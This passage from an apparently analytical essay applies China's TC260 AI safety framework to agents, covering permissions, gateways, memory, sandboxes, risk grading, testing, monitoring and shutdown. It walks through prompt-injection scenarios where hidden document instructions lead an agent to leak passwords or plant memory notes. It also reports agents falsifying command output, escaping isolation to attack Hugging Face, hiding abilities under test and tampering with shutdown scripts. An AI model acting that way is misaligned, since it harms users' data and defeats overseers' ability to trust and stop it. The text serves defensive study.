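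Limiting the agent is harder if the employee also wants it to email her colleagues a summary, because the task then requires both reading and sending. *DAY 3 // 解析LLM Agent中的「能力狀態機」防禦機制* (infi1156, 2026), another programmers' tutorial, describes an assistant that is allowed to search a company's internal messages and send external email. The assistant finds a secret access key in the messages and emails it outside the company. A checker that looks at each action separately approves both, although together they leak the key.

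The tutorial's remedy is to give the agent all its tools at the start and restrict it once it has read sensitive data. On the shared drive, an agent that opened a file of passwords would lose access to external email for the rest of the session. This is a good idea with two weaknesses. Someone has to have marked the file as sensitive, which seems unlikely on a drive that needs tidying. And because the agent starts with all its tools, a hostile document that it reads early could still get it to send a fraudulent message or delete things.

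Under Meta's 2025 "Rule of Two", as explained in *7.6 Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*, a chapter of an online guide, an agent should combine at most two of three properties in one session: it handles untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the deployer should add supervision or reliable verification.

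Even without email, the office agent has all three, because the drive holds both outsiders' documents and confidential files, and the agent can change things by moving or deleting files. The deployer could split the work between two agents, so that one reads the documents and proposes labels, and the other moves files according to the labels without seeing the text. The second agent would need to accept only labels from a fixed list, because otherwise a label could contain the hostile instruction.

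Under 虎嗅网's principle, an agent that hands work to another may pass on only permissions it has itself. If the office agent cannot send email, no helper it recruits can either. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent treated another's go-ahead as authorisation. Under this principle the go-ahead would have been invalid, because the agent that gave it did not have the permission itself. Enforcing the principle requires a program outside the agents to check permissions, since both agents apparently treated a message as enough.

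Landry Signé (2026) writes in *从管模型到管行为*, a Chinese digest of his Brookings Institution article, that very fine permissions cancel out the efficiency that made the agent attractive, while coarse ones let it act in unexpected ways. He considers least privilege, logs and human confirmation necessary but not enough to rule out harm from an agent that stays within its authority. For example, an agent with reasonable permissions could still file a company's contracts where nobody will find them.

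### Limits on planning

李 reports that a speaker at the computing conference proposed four prohibitions. An AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goal, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not acquire more, and call tools but not widen its own permissions. The last two are fairly easy to enforce, because a program can count resources and compare permissions. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has rewritten its goal. Developers can observe its actions and written reasoning, but neither reliably shows what goal it is pursuing.

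Under a practical planning limit, the agent first proposes a plan, and a separate program compares each later action with it. A reasonable plan for tidying a drive is "list files, compare, move, delete duplicates." Emailing passwords to a stranger does not fit that plan, so the program can stop the agent there. If the hidden instruction had told the agent to delete all older versions of the company's contracts, the comparison might not have helped, because that looks a lot like tidying and the employee's request was vague about what counts as a duplicate.

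eeedxxi (2026), in *[3分鐘 AI Agent導論] Day29*, an introductory tutorial, recommends another limit, a cap on the number of retries or operations, after which the agent hands the task back to a person. Suppose the agent can't open some files on the drive because they have passwords. With a cap of three attempts, it reports the problem after the third. Without a cap, it may start looking for the passwords elsewhere, which is roughly what the request in the price list was for, though here no attacker is involved.

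This limit seems to me the best match for clause 2.1.1(d), in which a model breaks rules in order to finish a job.

Several of OpenAI's test tasks were impossible, and a cap on failed attempts would have given the agents fewer opportunities to look for a workaround. Anyone can test such a cap by giving an agent an impossible task and counting its attempts. Choosing the right limit is difficult because persistence also makes agents useful on long tasks.

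### Tools and plug-ins

Tools need checking when a company installs them and again whenever an agent uses them. The first check addresses TC260's warning about flawed skills and plug-ins (2.1.4(b)). If the office agent uses a free plug-in to find duplicates, someone should find out who made it and whether it sends data anywhere.

Approving an agent once, at launch, is not enough, because its capabilities can change. 虎嗅网 gives the example of an agent that starts the morning able only to read email, gains the ability to send it that afternoon, connects to the company database the next day and has access to payments a week later. An assessment from the first morning would no longer cover everything the agent can do. A sensible deployer would repeat the assessment with every new tool.

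The second check is necessary because tool calls that look alike to a computer can have very different consequences. Opening a weather page and paying a supplier five million yuan may each be a single call. 虎嗅网 recommends a design in which the agent only submits a request, and a separate layer allows, refuses or delays it, asks a person, or runs it in a sandbox. Alibaba Cloud sells a gateway that works similarly. It intercepts each call an agent makes through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, and evaluates who is asking, for what operation, on which resource and in what context.

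The commentary's sample rules are simple:

- A payment above 50,000 yuan goes to a person for approval.
- A deletion of more than 100 files waits five minutes while the system notifies an administrator.
- The system refuses any connection to an internet domain that is not on an approved list.

These rules can be tested, unlike "prevent misuse of tools". In the example, the third rule blocks an upload to the attacker's site if the command line's traffic also passes through the gateway. The second rule catches a mass deletion, but an agent that deletes 90 files at a time would never trigger it, so the rule should count deletions over the whole task.

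The command line is also hard to control through a gateway, because "run a command" counts as one tool but the command may do almost anything. The deployer can allow only a short list of commands, which makes the agent less flexible, or try to work out what each command will do, which is difficult. A gateway that examines only outgoing requests also misses contaminated responses, another risk on TC260's list. Signé objects more broadly that controls applied while an agent is running depend on rules written beforehand, although they can intercept known violations.

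No single gateway could cover everything, because the company controls its files, the cloud provider its servers, the phone maker its devices and the bank its transfers. 虎嗅网 expects each to keep its own checks. Separate checks give an attacker more obstacles, but they also give large platforms an excuse to shut out competitors' agents in the name of safety. The commentary calls for clear rules that outsiders can verify and appeal against.

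### Memory

A hostile instruction can remain in an agent's memory after the document that contained it is deleted. Suppose a gateway stops the office agent from emailing the passwords, but the agent has already saved a note to send supplier files to the outside address. The employee deletes the price list and assumes the problem is solved. Two weeks later, she asks the agent to send a contract to a supplier, and the agent finds the note and may send the contract to the outside address.

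TC260 distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the current context, from long-term "vector" memory, which typically retrieves stored notes by similarity of meaning. Clearing the session removes a false note from short-term memory. In long-term memory, the note may surface in any task that resembles the original one, so the deployer needs a check when the agent saves a note and another when it recalls one. A simple rule would be to record the source of every note and never treat a note from an outside document as an instruction. A tester can plant such a note and see whether the agent follows it. The rule fails if the agent summarises several documents into one note and loses track of the source of each sentence.

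Preventing the theft of memories requires access rules in the database itself. eeedxxi describes rules that determine who may do what to each row of data, enforced with information about the user that the agent cannot forge. These rules work even if every earlier control has failed. An agent might follow an injected instruction and write a program with no permission checks, but the database would still block it from reading another employee's records. However, the rules can't detect false information in a note that the employee is entitled to read.

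### Isolation

A sandbox limits the damage from an agent's bad decisions. For the office agent, the deployer could copy the shared folder into an isolated environment without internet access and run the agent's commands there. If the agent follows the instructions in the price list, it can find only the passwords in that folder and cannot send them anywhere. The original files also remain intact if the agent deletes the wrong ones.

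This arrangement is weakest at the end, when someone transfers the result to the real drive. A program that automatically copies every change will also copy mistaken deletions. The deployer could have the program list the deletions before making them, or keep the old version for a month.

Isolation also has to cover every route the agent has to the outside, which it failed to do for the Tsinghua student's agent and for Kimi K3. A tester can check for such failures beforehand by trying to open an outside website or a forbidden file from within the environment. An environment that passes may still have another exit that a capable agent could find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on secure infrastructure for evaluations, so it evidently treats this as a matter for further research.

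### Human approval

Version 2.0 calls for "a human control system" at critical points, in the Carnegie Endowment's translation, but as worded this is only an aim. To test it, an inspector would need to know which actions are critical, who has to approve them and what happens if nobody answers.

eeedxxi suggests asking a person before sensitive, irreversible or otherwise risky actions, such as large refunds, at least until a team has enough confidence in the agent. Approval has to come before the action because, as Signé notes, agents work much faster than people can intervene. For the shared drive, this would mean asking before permanent deletions and before any message leaves the company. Moving a file to another folder is easy to undo and needs no approval. Who may take decisions with legal consequences is a separate question, which China's May 2026 rules on agents address.

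If the employee had to approve each of the 2,000 files, at five seconds each, she would spend nearly three hours clicking and would probably stop reading long before the end. 虎嗅网 warns that constant requests train people to approve without thinking. It recommends saving human attention for actions with serious consequences and providing ways to interrupt the agent and reverse its actions.

The wording of a request also matters. The employee might well agree to "Send archive to supplier?", but a request that shows the outside address and the file names gives her a real chance to notice the attack. The deployer's program should take these details from the pending action rather than the agent's description, because an agent that has accepted the hostile instruction may describe the email as part of the tidying. The employee still has to know that the address isn't her supplier's. At the computing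 conference, Hu Xia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory compared technical protection to a seat belt and stressed that the user's own awareness of safety is equally important.

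## Grading, testing and monitoring agents

Principle 1.2 ties the amount of control to a risk grade, based on use scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. A company that applied every control to every agent might soon spend more on supervision than the agents saved. Wen Yuheng described this grading to CCTV News as a dynamic balance, with more measures required when a risk turns out to be high and fewer when it turns out to be low.

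### From three criteria to five levels

The grading principles are in Appendix 1. According to SESEC, Version 2.0 already sorted risks into five levels by the same three criteria. TC260 has since set out a grading method in a draft national standard, which Mok (2026) dates to 15 July 2026 in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The steps below come from that draft and may differ from Appendix 1.

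According to China Briefing, a publication for foreign investors, the developer or operator first describes the application's scenario (such as finance or healthcare), its task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control), and its capability and autonomy. They then judge how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assign one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. If several levels apply, the strictest one counts. The draft's three dimensions don't include scale of use, so it presumably affects the grade through severity.

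Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, and China Briefing both give 13 September 2027 as the closing date for consultation on the draft. The year may be a mistake for 2026, which would make the consultation exactly 60 days long, a common length for such consultations in China. If so, it closed the day before TC260 released the framework.

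Two agents show how the grading works. The office agent tidies a shared drive and has access to a single folder and no email. A bank's agent answers questions from two million customers and makes transfers for them. Their scenarios clearly differ, and so do their tasks, because someone can move a misplaced file back but may never recover a transfer. Their intelligence could be identical, since both might run on the same model. The next step is to judge likelihood and severity in each of the five risk domains in the draft's appendix. The grades here are illustrative, not official.

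| Risk domain | Office agent | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | General: might delete files in one folder | Major: an attacker might use it to empty accounts |
| Information | General: might misfile confidential documents | Relatively serious: might reveal customers' data |
| Physical world | Low | Low |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Low | General: might mislead many people about their finances |
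| Ethics | Low | General: might treat some customers unfairly |
| **Overall** | **General** | **Major** |

The strictest-level rule gives the bank agent a much stricter grade than an average would. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the agent's average is 2.4, which rounds to "general", the same as the office agent's overall grade. Averaging would let the bank agent's harmlessness in the physical world offset the danger to people's savings.

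Changing an agent's permissions can also change its grade. If the office agent regains email and an unrestricted command line, malicious instructions in a document could make it leak passwords, and "relatively serious" would be a more accurate grade. If the bank lets its agent pay only people the customer has paid before, up to 1,000 yuan a day, the worst case is less severe and the grade may fall. China Briefing expects companies to design products around a target level in this way. That is a good incentive if it leads them to remove access the agent doesn't need, but some may just understate what the agent can do.

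Likelihood is much harder to judge than severity, especially for events that have hardly ever happened. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes how CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, ranks risks based partly on their likelihood and severity. CAICT gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority. Rare catastrophes often rank this low because a low estimate of their likelihood offsets their extreme severity.

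*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026) finds existing grading schemes fragmented and proposes a new one with three levels. It adapts DREAD, a scoring method from software security that considers a flaw's potential damage, how many users it affects, and how easily an attacker can find, exploit and reproduce it. The original DREAD suits a hijacked agent better than one that strays by itself, because an agent can stray without anyone finding or exploiting a flaw.

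Buyers could easily confuse the five risk levels with the five protection levels in the June 2026 industry guide to assistant agents. A bank would want its agent to have a low risk level but a high protection level. 曹 and 向 report that L1 means basic protection, L2 adds auditing, L3 covers the whole life cycle, L4 covers work across systems and organisations, and L5 should withstand advanced, persistent attackers.

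### Tests before release

The same guide lists several ways to assess an agent, including document review, configuration checks, penetration testing and tests of the business process. For the bank agent, a document review would show whether the bank has a rule on large transfers. A configuration check would show whether the payment system has the limit set by that rule. In a penetration test, specialists would try to break in and get round the limit. A business process test would run ordinary requests, such as one from a customer who changes her mind halfway through a payment.

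In adversarial testing, testers attack both the model and the software around it. They might hide an instruction in an invoice, return false data from a tool or plant a note in the agent's memory. They should then check the account to see whether any money has moved, because an agent may refuse in its reply and still have made the transfer.

An agent that passes every test may still fail in use. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers will look for cases the testers missed.

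*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, a paper in a Chinese computing journal, puts the limits of testing down to logic. It sorts safety questions into three levels:

- **R1:** a procedure can settle the question in advance. For example, a program can check whether the agent's permission list includes payments.
- **R2:** people can discover that a system is unsafe only after the fact. If an agent ever sends a password to a stranger, the log will show it, but no period of good behaviour proves that it never will.
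- **R3:** even discovering that a system is unsafe is not guaranteed. An agent that will never finish a task is a simple example, because an observer can't distinguish it from one that is merely slow.

The paper argues that AI has not yet reached R3, but governance urgently needs to shift from proof in advance to control during operation, with gates, rollback, isolation, graded permissions and people in the loop. The conclusion is sensible, though undecidability is probably not the main reason for it. Undecidability concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, and a real agent has limited amounts of both. Someone could in principle check everything the bank agent might do in an hour, but there are far too many possibilities to do this in practice.

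### Company, outside verifier and regulator

Li Yangchun, whose academy helped draft the framework, told CCTV News that tests should change as the technology does and fit the setting where it is used. He wants staged assessments and emergency tests throughout the process. He also described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators.

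The bank knows its agent best and can test it every day, but it also wants to launch the agent. An outside verifier is more independent, but the company it examines will often be paying it. China Briefing reports that specialist firms charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for help with a single generative AI filing, the registration that China requires before public release. A firm that depends on such fees may hesitate to fail a client. Regulators don't have that conflict of interest, but they can examine only a few systems, so spot checks work mainly as a deterrent.

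Li spoke as if this system already existed, but in the same report Wang Zhiwei admitted that routine testing has gaps around poisoned data, backdoors and guardrails, all of which affect agents. Having an outsider confirm a company's assessment of its own agent adds little if neither has a good test for backdoors.

Better tests may take time. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) acknowledges in the preface to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that testing is getting harder and that defences are still exploratory. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report by a major standards body that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, so much of the groundwork is still at the proposal stage. There has been some progress on verifiers, with the China Information Technology Security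 Evaluation Center publishing a guide in June 2026 for firms applying for a first-level qualification in AI security services.

Outside the official system, Concordia AI runs its own risk monitor for frontier models. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The monitor had moved to version 2.0 in July, so a change of method may account for part of the rise. The May result suggests that a single overall safety score could hide a lack of progress on loss of control, which matters most for agents.

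### The industry ministry's benchmark

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre led by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice on 13 July 2026 to recruit companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Applications were due the next day. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry required a standardised testing platform.

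The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and evaluate generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered or random inputs to see which ones make it fail. The stated targets are false outputs, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety barriers).

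No results seem to have appeared since. The plan would help with Wang's complaint about guardrails, because regular jailbreak tests measure how strong they are. It looks less useful for agents, because none of the six dimensions is specifically about permissions, tools or memory. A model can score well on all six and still delete the wrong folder. Fuzzing could be adapted to agents fairly easily, by altering the documents an agent reads and the responses it gets from tools, then checking its actions instead of its words.

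### Logs, alerts and audit

Once the bank agent is running, the bank needs a record of each task and every tool call, including the call's exact content, the response, and the permission or person that allowed it. The gateway that handles the calls should write this record, because an agent that writes its own log can falsify it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with command output. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the bank should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

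Detecting abnormal behaviour means comparing this record with fixed rules or with the agent's usual pattern. A rule might raise an alert whenever the agent opens the account of someone who isn't in the conversation. A statistical monitor might flag an agent that normally looks up three records per request and has just looked up 400. Rules are easier to test, while a statistical monitor can catch behaviour nobody thought to forbid. However, it may miss an agent that starts misbehaving gradually or has misbehaved from the start.

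Checking false alarms can take a lot of staff time. Suppose the bank agent handles a million tasks a day, of which ten go badly wrong. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones will raise about 1,010 alerts a day, fewer than ten of them real. At five minutes per alert, checking them takes more than ten people working full time. A bank can probably justify that for an agent with a "major" grade. The owner of the office agent could reasonably settle for a few fixed rules and a weekly look at the log.

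An alert also has to reach someone who can judge its severity. TC260 issued a practice guide in September 2025 for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Companies need to grade incidents separately from agents because an agent with a low risk grade can still cause a serious incident. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央视新闻 that industry bodies should pass on incidents and warnings to users and security firms, which could let a bank test its own agents for a problem found at another bank.

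In an audit, someone other than the operator later reviews the record to establish what happened and who approved it. The June guide requires banks to be able to trace every step of a transaction, but a log that detailed also holds a lot of customers' personal data, which makes it a target for theft. Wang named the overlap between AI, data security and personal information as another gap, where both the compliance requirements and the technical tools need work.

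### Models that recognise a test

In Box 1, TC260 describes models that underperform or hide their actions when they notice a test. This behaviour could make an agent's grade unreliable, as well as the test results. Intelligence is one of the grading criteria, so an agent whose model hides its abilities could get a lower grade and therefore fewer controls. More tests would not fix the problem, because the 3/*n* calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

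Li's changing, realistic tests partly address this by making it harder for a model to identify familiar questions, though it may still detect that the customers are invented or that payments never arrive. Spot checks could go further if regulators used data from live systems. An inspector could draw 1,000 real tasks from the bank's log, have the agent repeat them in a copy of the bank's systems, and compare its behaviour with the original records. A large difference would suggest that the agent can distinguish the copy from the live systems, or that the copy is inaccurate.

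Monitoring during operation deals with concealed misbehaviour better than testing does, because a model that behaves well only in tests will eventually do something wrong where the gateway records it, though the harm may be done by then. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes five warning levels. The lowest applies only if nobody has observed signs of loss of control in research, testing or production, so good test results could not offset bad behaviour in use.

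None of these measures reveals an ability that a model never uses. If the model behind the bank agent can write working attack software but performs badly whenever a tester asks for it, an ordinary log will look normal until the model uses that ability. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, may help, but the think tank's list of concerning behaviours also includes concealing reasoning from these tools. A cautious grader could assume that a model has every ability that similar models have shown, whatever its own score. That would put some harmless agents in too high a grade, and it would not help in grading a model that is ahead of all the others.

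There is still little evidence that models hide abilities, so for now, missing tests are probably a bigger problem for most companies than models that recognize when they are being tested. The limits on permissions and tools are worth having either way, since most of them do not depend on a test score.

### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox can produce evidence from real use before a full release. TC260 devotes section 4.3 to sandboxes and calls in its title for a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" mechanism. Li linked the sandbox to what officials call "running alongside," in which regulators keep adjusting the rules as the technology develops.

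In a hypothetical trial of the bank agent, the bank and the regulator agree on 500 volunteers, a limit of 1,000 yuan per transfer and a period of three months. The regulator sees the log and every alert. If the agent pays the wrong person, the bank refunds the customer, reports the fault and corrects it, without the penalty it might otherwise face. After three months the regulator can end the trial, extend it or let the bank raise the limits. Principle 1.1 recommends such trials but leaves these points open, so a real trial would have to settle them.

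Such a trial partly addresses the problem of models that can detect tests, because the customers and the money are real. But it is too small to reveal rare failures. If each of the 500 volunteers makes 20 requests, the bank gets 10,000 tasks, no more than in the earlier calculation. Volunteers may also be more careful than the average customer, and criminals have little reason to attack an agent that can move only 1,000 yuan at a time. The regulator would learn more by raising the limits in steps and treating each step as a new trial with a new grade.

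## Stopping and withdrawing a dangerous agent

Raising an agent's limits step by step is reasonable only if someone can quickly lower them again. TC260 treats this as an open problem. In Box 1, it lists people's ability to interrupt an AI among the things now in doubt because models behave unexpectedly. Its principles call for rapid response, an emergency response system and timely measures against dangers to the public, but don't specify what should trigger a stop, who orders it or how fast it must happen. According to 央视新闻, companies should also improve their internal emergency procedures to detect, locate and deal with problems, and should plan for a product's exit (退出) as well as its launch.

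A company that wants to follow these principles has to fill in the details. The procedures below are examples, not TC260's wording, and again use the office agent and the bank agent.

### One task, one agent or the whole product

If the bank agent tries to pay the wrong person, the bank can cancel that payment, switch the agent off, or ask the developer to withdraw the product from every customer.

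| Step | Possible trigger | Who can order it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one task | A payment to an account the customer never mentioned | The gateway, the customer or an employee | Before the money leaves | The agent's other tasks |
| Disable one deployed agent | The same fault in several conversations, or a stolen credential | The bank's duty officer | Within minutes | Other companies' agents on the same model |
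| Withdraw a product or model | A fault in the model or in shared software | The developer, perhaps on a regulator's order | Within hours if the developer hosts it | Copies that other people control |

The right step depends on where the fault is, which the bank often won't know at first. Cancelling one payment is enough if the customer's request was ambiguous, but if someone has planted a false account number in the agent's long-term memory, the next conversation may go wrong in the same way. A sensible compromise is to block all transfers but let the agent keep answering questions while staff investigate.

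Human takeover can be slow. If the bank disables the agent in the middle of 2,000 conversations and 40 employees are available to take over, they need five hours at six minutes per conversation. The bank should therefore decide beforehand which customers come first, probably those with a half-finished payment. The employees also need to see what each customer asked for, what the agent has already done and what is still pending. This information should come from the gateway's record, not from the agent's own summary.

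### Stopping without causing new damage

Suppose an agent is sending 300 salary payments for a small company and the bank stops it after 120. If an employee restarts the job from the beginning, 120 people get paid twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment system refuse any number it has already processed.

Stopping an agent safely is harder when it controls a robot. TC260 names surgery, transport and industrial production as settings where embodied AI can injure people or damage property. Cutting power to a surgical robot mid-operation may be more dangerous than letting it withdraw its instrument first. Such robots have to stop by moving to a safe state that engineers have defined in advance.

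TC260 also warns that in automated warehouses and groups of unmanned vehicles, one machine's failure can spread to the others. Deliberately stopping one machine could also make others fail if they are waiting for it. Office software has a milder version of this problem. At the computing conference that 李 covered, Xiao Yajun of Huawei's cybersecurity department said agents might form unprecedented "super-complex systems", and that the biggest challenge is keeping them within set boundaries. Anyone who wants to stop one agent needs to know which others it has started or given work to.

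After the model is stopped, programs the agent launched on other computers may also keep running, and emails it scheduled may still be sent. The operator should therefore close the gateway, end the programs the agent started and revoke its credentials. Revocation works immediately only if the receiving system checks each credential with its issuer. Otherwise, a credential may keep working until it expires.

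### Agents that accept being stopped

Some models have tampered with shutdown scripts, according to Box 1, so the stop mechanism should not depend on the agent's cooperation. It would still help if agents had no reason to resist. 虎嗅网's *欢迎来到AGI时代，但关机键在哪里？* (2026), an essay on AI control, describes the theory that an AI completely certain its goal is right may see a shutdown as interference and try to prevent it, while one that remains uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept correction. Researchers call willingness to accept correction corrigibility.

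An example shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose the bank agent thinks there is an 80% chance that a payment is what the customer wants, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that it is a mistake, worth −30. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Letting a person check first and stop a mistake has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. More generally, if *U* is the value of the action, acting at once is worth E[*U*], switching off is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either.

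If the agent is 100% certain, paying at once and waiting for the check are both worth 10. The check then has no benefit, so even a slight delay gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

The argument holds only if the person judges correctly and the agent has the same goals as the customer. The main goal of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was to pass a test, and being stopped would have made that less likely. Developers also don't normally write values like these into a language model. They can only try to train it to accept correction. Corrigibility is therefore a useful second line of defence, behind a stop mechanism that the agent can't reach.

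### Who decides, and how fast

After the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 20 members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI with questions. The company replied that it was developing an "automatic shutdown" capability. 虎嗅网, drawing on a Reuters report, points out that the reply gave little detail on which behaviours would trigger a shutdown, how the shutdown would work or who would decide.

OpenAI was more specific about speed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged roughly five actions a minute. At that rate, they would take about three more actions in 35 seconds, but nearly 1,200 if staff first spent four hours discussing whether to give the order.

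Deciding to stop an agent is therefore likely to take longer than stopping it. In June, OpenAI's on-call responders saw no need to stop the test, so a faster halt system would have made no difference.

One remedy is to agree beforehand on what should trigger a stop and have a program stop the agent automatically. In an isolated test, for example, any connection to the outside internet could stop the run, and a person would have to approve a restart. A false alarm in such a test would waste only some computing time.

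This would not work for the bank agent. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts a day, nearly all false. If each alert disabled the whole agent, the bank would be switching it off about every minute and a half. A single alert should instead pause only the task that triggered it. The bank could disable the agent only after one confirmed credential theft or, say, five confirmed faults of the same kind within an hour.

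虎嗅网 suggests that weaker but more trustworthy models may have to supervise stronger ones. Such a supervisor could react faster than a person and might be easier for people to understand. But it may fail to notice a trick that only the stronger model could think of, so it seems safer to let it stop an agent than approve a restart.

OpenAI has also stopped work on a larger scale, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test their containment. The pause shows that a leading developer can halt important work for eleven days over an incident much smaller than July's.

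OpenAI's shutdown is less useful as a model for withdrawing a product, because OpenAI was stopping its own research on computers it controls, with no customers in the middle of a payment. The 35 seconds are also counted from the order to stop, not from the first sign of trouble. Even so, an inspector can test a figure like this, unlike the "rapid response" that TC260 calls for in principle 1.2.

### Before the agent comes back

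After stopping an agent, the bank should first preserve the evidence. Restarting the agent may erase its working memory and temporary files, so staff should copy these and the gateway's log before attempting any repairs. The agent then needs new credentials, even if there is no proof that the old ones were stolen.

Some of an agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. The office agent's owner can move a misplaced file back if the log shows where it was. The bank can refund a customer, although the money it sent to a stranger may be gone. Nobody can take back a leaked password, so the owner has to change it and check whether anyone has used it. The agent's memory is easy to overlook. If the bank restores the agent from a copy made after the attack, it also restores the false account number stored in that memory.

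The bank could bring the agent back online once it passes a repeat of the incident in a copy of the bank's systems. This is more practical than keeping the agent offline until someone has found the cause, which may take very long because, as TC260 warns in clause 2.1.2(a), the opaque reasoning of deep learning systems makes faults hard to correct quickly or trace to their source.

OpenAI's experience in July suggests that recreating the original incident exactly is not an adequate test. Its agents would presumably have passed a test that checked only whether the old route was closed, but they found new ways to get online within a day of the restart. A better test gives the agent the same reason to break the rules, such as a task it can't finish within them, and varies the routes it could use to get online.

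The bank could then bring the agent back with a transfer limit of 100 yuan and raise the limit over several weeks. Someone other than the manager whose targets depend on the agent should approve this.

Sometimes the bank should retire the agent permanently. This means closing its accounts, cancelling its scheduled jobs, and deleting customer data that the bank has no reason to keep. The bank also has to find every other program that still calls the agent. A thief could use a forgotten agent that still has a valid credential, especially since nobody is likely to be watching its log.

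### Recalling a model that anyone can download

City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that China's May 2026 policy on agents provides for product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, and leaves low-risk sectors to regulate themselves. Whether a developer can recall an agent depends mainly on who holds the model.

| | Model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model that others run |
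|---|---|---|
| Stop one task | Deployer or developer | Deployer |
| Disable one agent | Deployer or developer | Deployer, or the owner of the server |
| Repair the model | Developer, for all users at once | Each operator, by installing the new version |
| Withdraw it everywhere | Developer refuses all requests | Nobody can |
| Deal with an operator who won't cooperate | Developer closes the account | Banks, websites and cloud providers block the agent |

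The developer of a hosted model can turn it off on its own servers, after which no agent that depends on it can plan. The customers' software stays on their computers, and programs that the agents have already started may still need cleaning up.

With an open-weight model, the developer can remove the official download, publish a repaired version and warn users. None of this affects a copy on someone else's computer, as TC260 concedes in clause 2.1.1(b). If 10,000 organisations run a faulty model and 95% of them install the repaired version, the other 500 can still use the faulty one. Those 500 are likely to be the less careful organisations and those that want to keep the fault.

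An agent is easier to stop than the model it is built on. Besides the model's weights, it needs accounts, payment services, servers and network connections to act in the world, and the companies that provide these services can cut it off. The bank can disable its agent just as quickly whether it runs on an open model or a hosted one. Cutting off services is much less effective against a criminal who runs a copy on his own hardware and breaks in with stolen credentials.

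The framework apparently also addresses misuse of open models. In 央视新闻's interview with Wen Yuheng, the interviewer said that version 3.0 specifies which acts are prohibited when downloading and using open-source models. In the excerpts China Daily published, Wen said the framework also calls for stronger management of the safety of the open-source ecosystem. Prohibitions may influence companies that care about their reputation or their relations with the regulator, but they provide no way to recover a copy of a model from someone who ignores them.

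Defenders of open models can point to real benefits of release, though these mostly don't address whether a released model can be recalled. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defence. Hugging Face did roughly this when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion. During an incident, it helps to have a tool that no supplier can restrict or switch off. A hospital can also keep using a version of an open model that it has tested, whereas the developer of a hosted model may change or withdraw it at an inconvenient time.

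Someone who downloads a model can't tell what it will do by reading the billions of numbers it contains. Having a copy does let outsiders run as many tests as they like, including tests the developer didn't think of or didn't want to pay for. They may find a fault earlier that way, but they still can't repair everyone else's copy.

Both sides of this argument seem to hold, since open models can help many defenders and still be impossible to recall. Developers should therefore test an open model more thoroughly before release than a hosted one of similar ability, because they can't control every copy afterwards.

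### Reporting an incident

After an operator stops a dangerous agent, the authorities may also expect a report. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), by David Cowhig, who runs a blog of translations from Chinese, reproduces an answer from ChatGPT on how China would handle a dangerous AI event. According to the chatbot, organisations must report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within one to four hours, and the state can punish them for hiding an incident, reporting it late or giving false information. Individuals can also report incidents directly to the CAC through a system called 12387. Because a chatbot's summary is not a legal source, a company should take its deadline from the official rules.

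If the deadlines are similar, the bank would have to report before it knew whether its agent had gone wrong by itself or been attacked. A useful first report would cover what the agent did, which systems it reached, what the bank has switched off and what it doesn't know yet. The bank could explain the cause later. The same staff will be writing the report and trying to restore the service, which is another reason to copy the logs at once.

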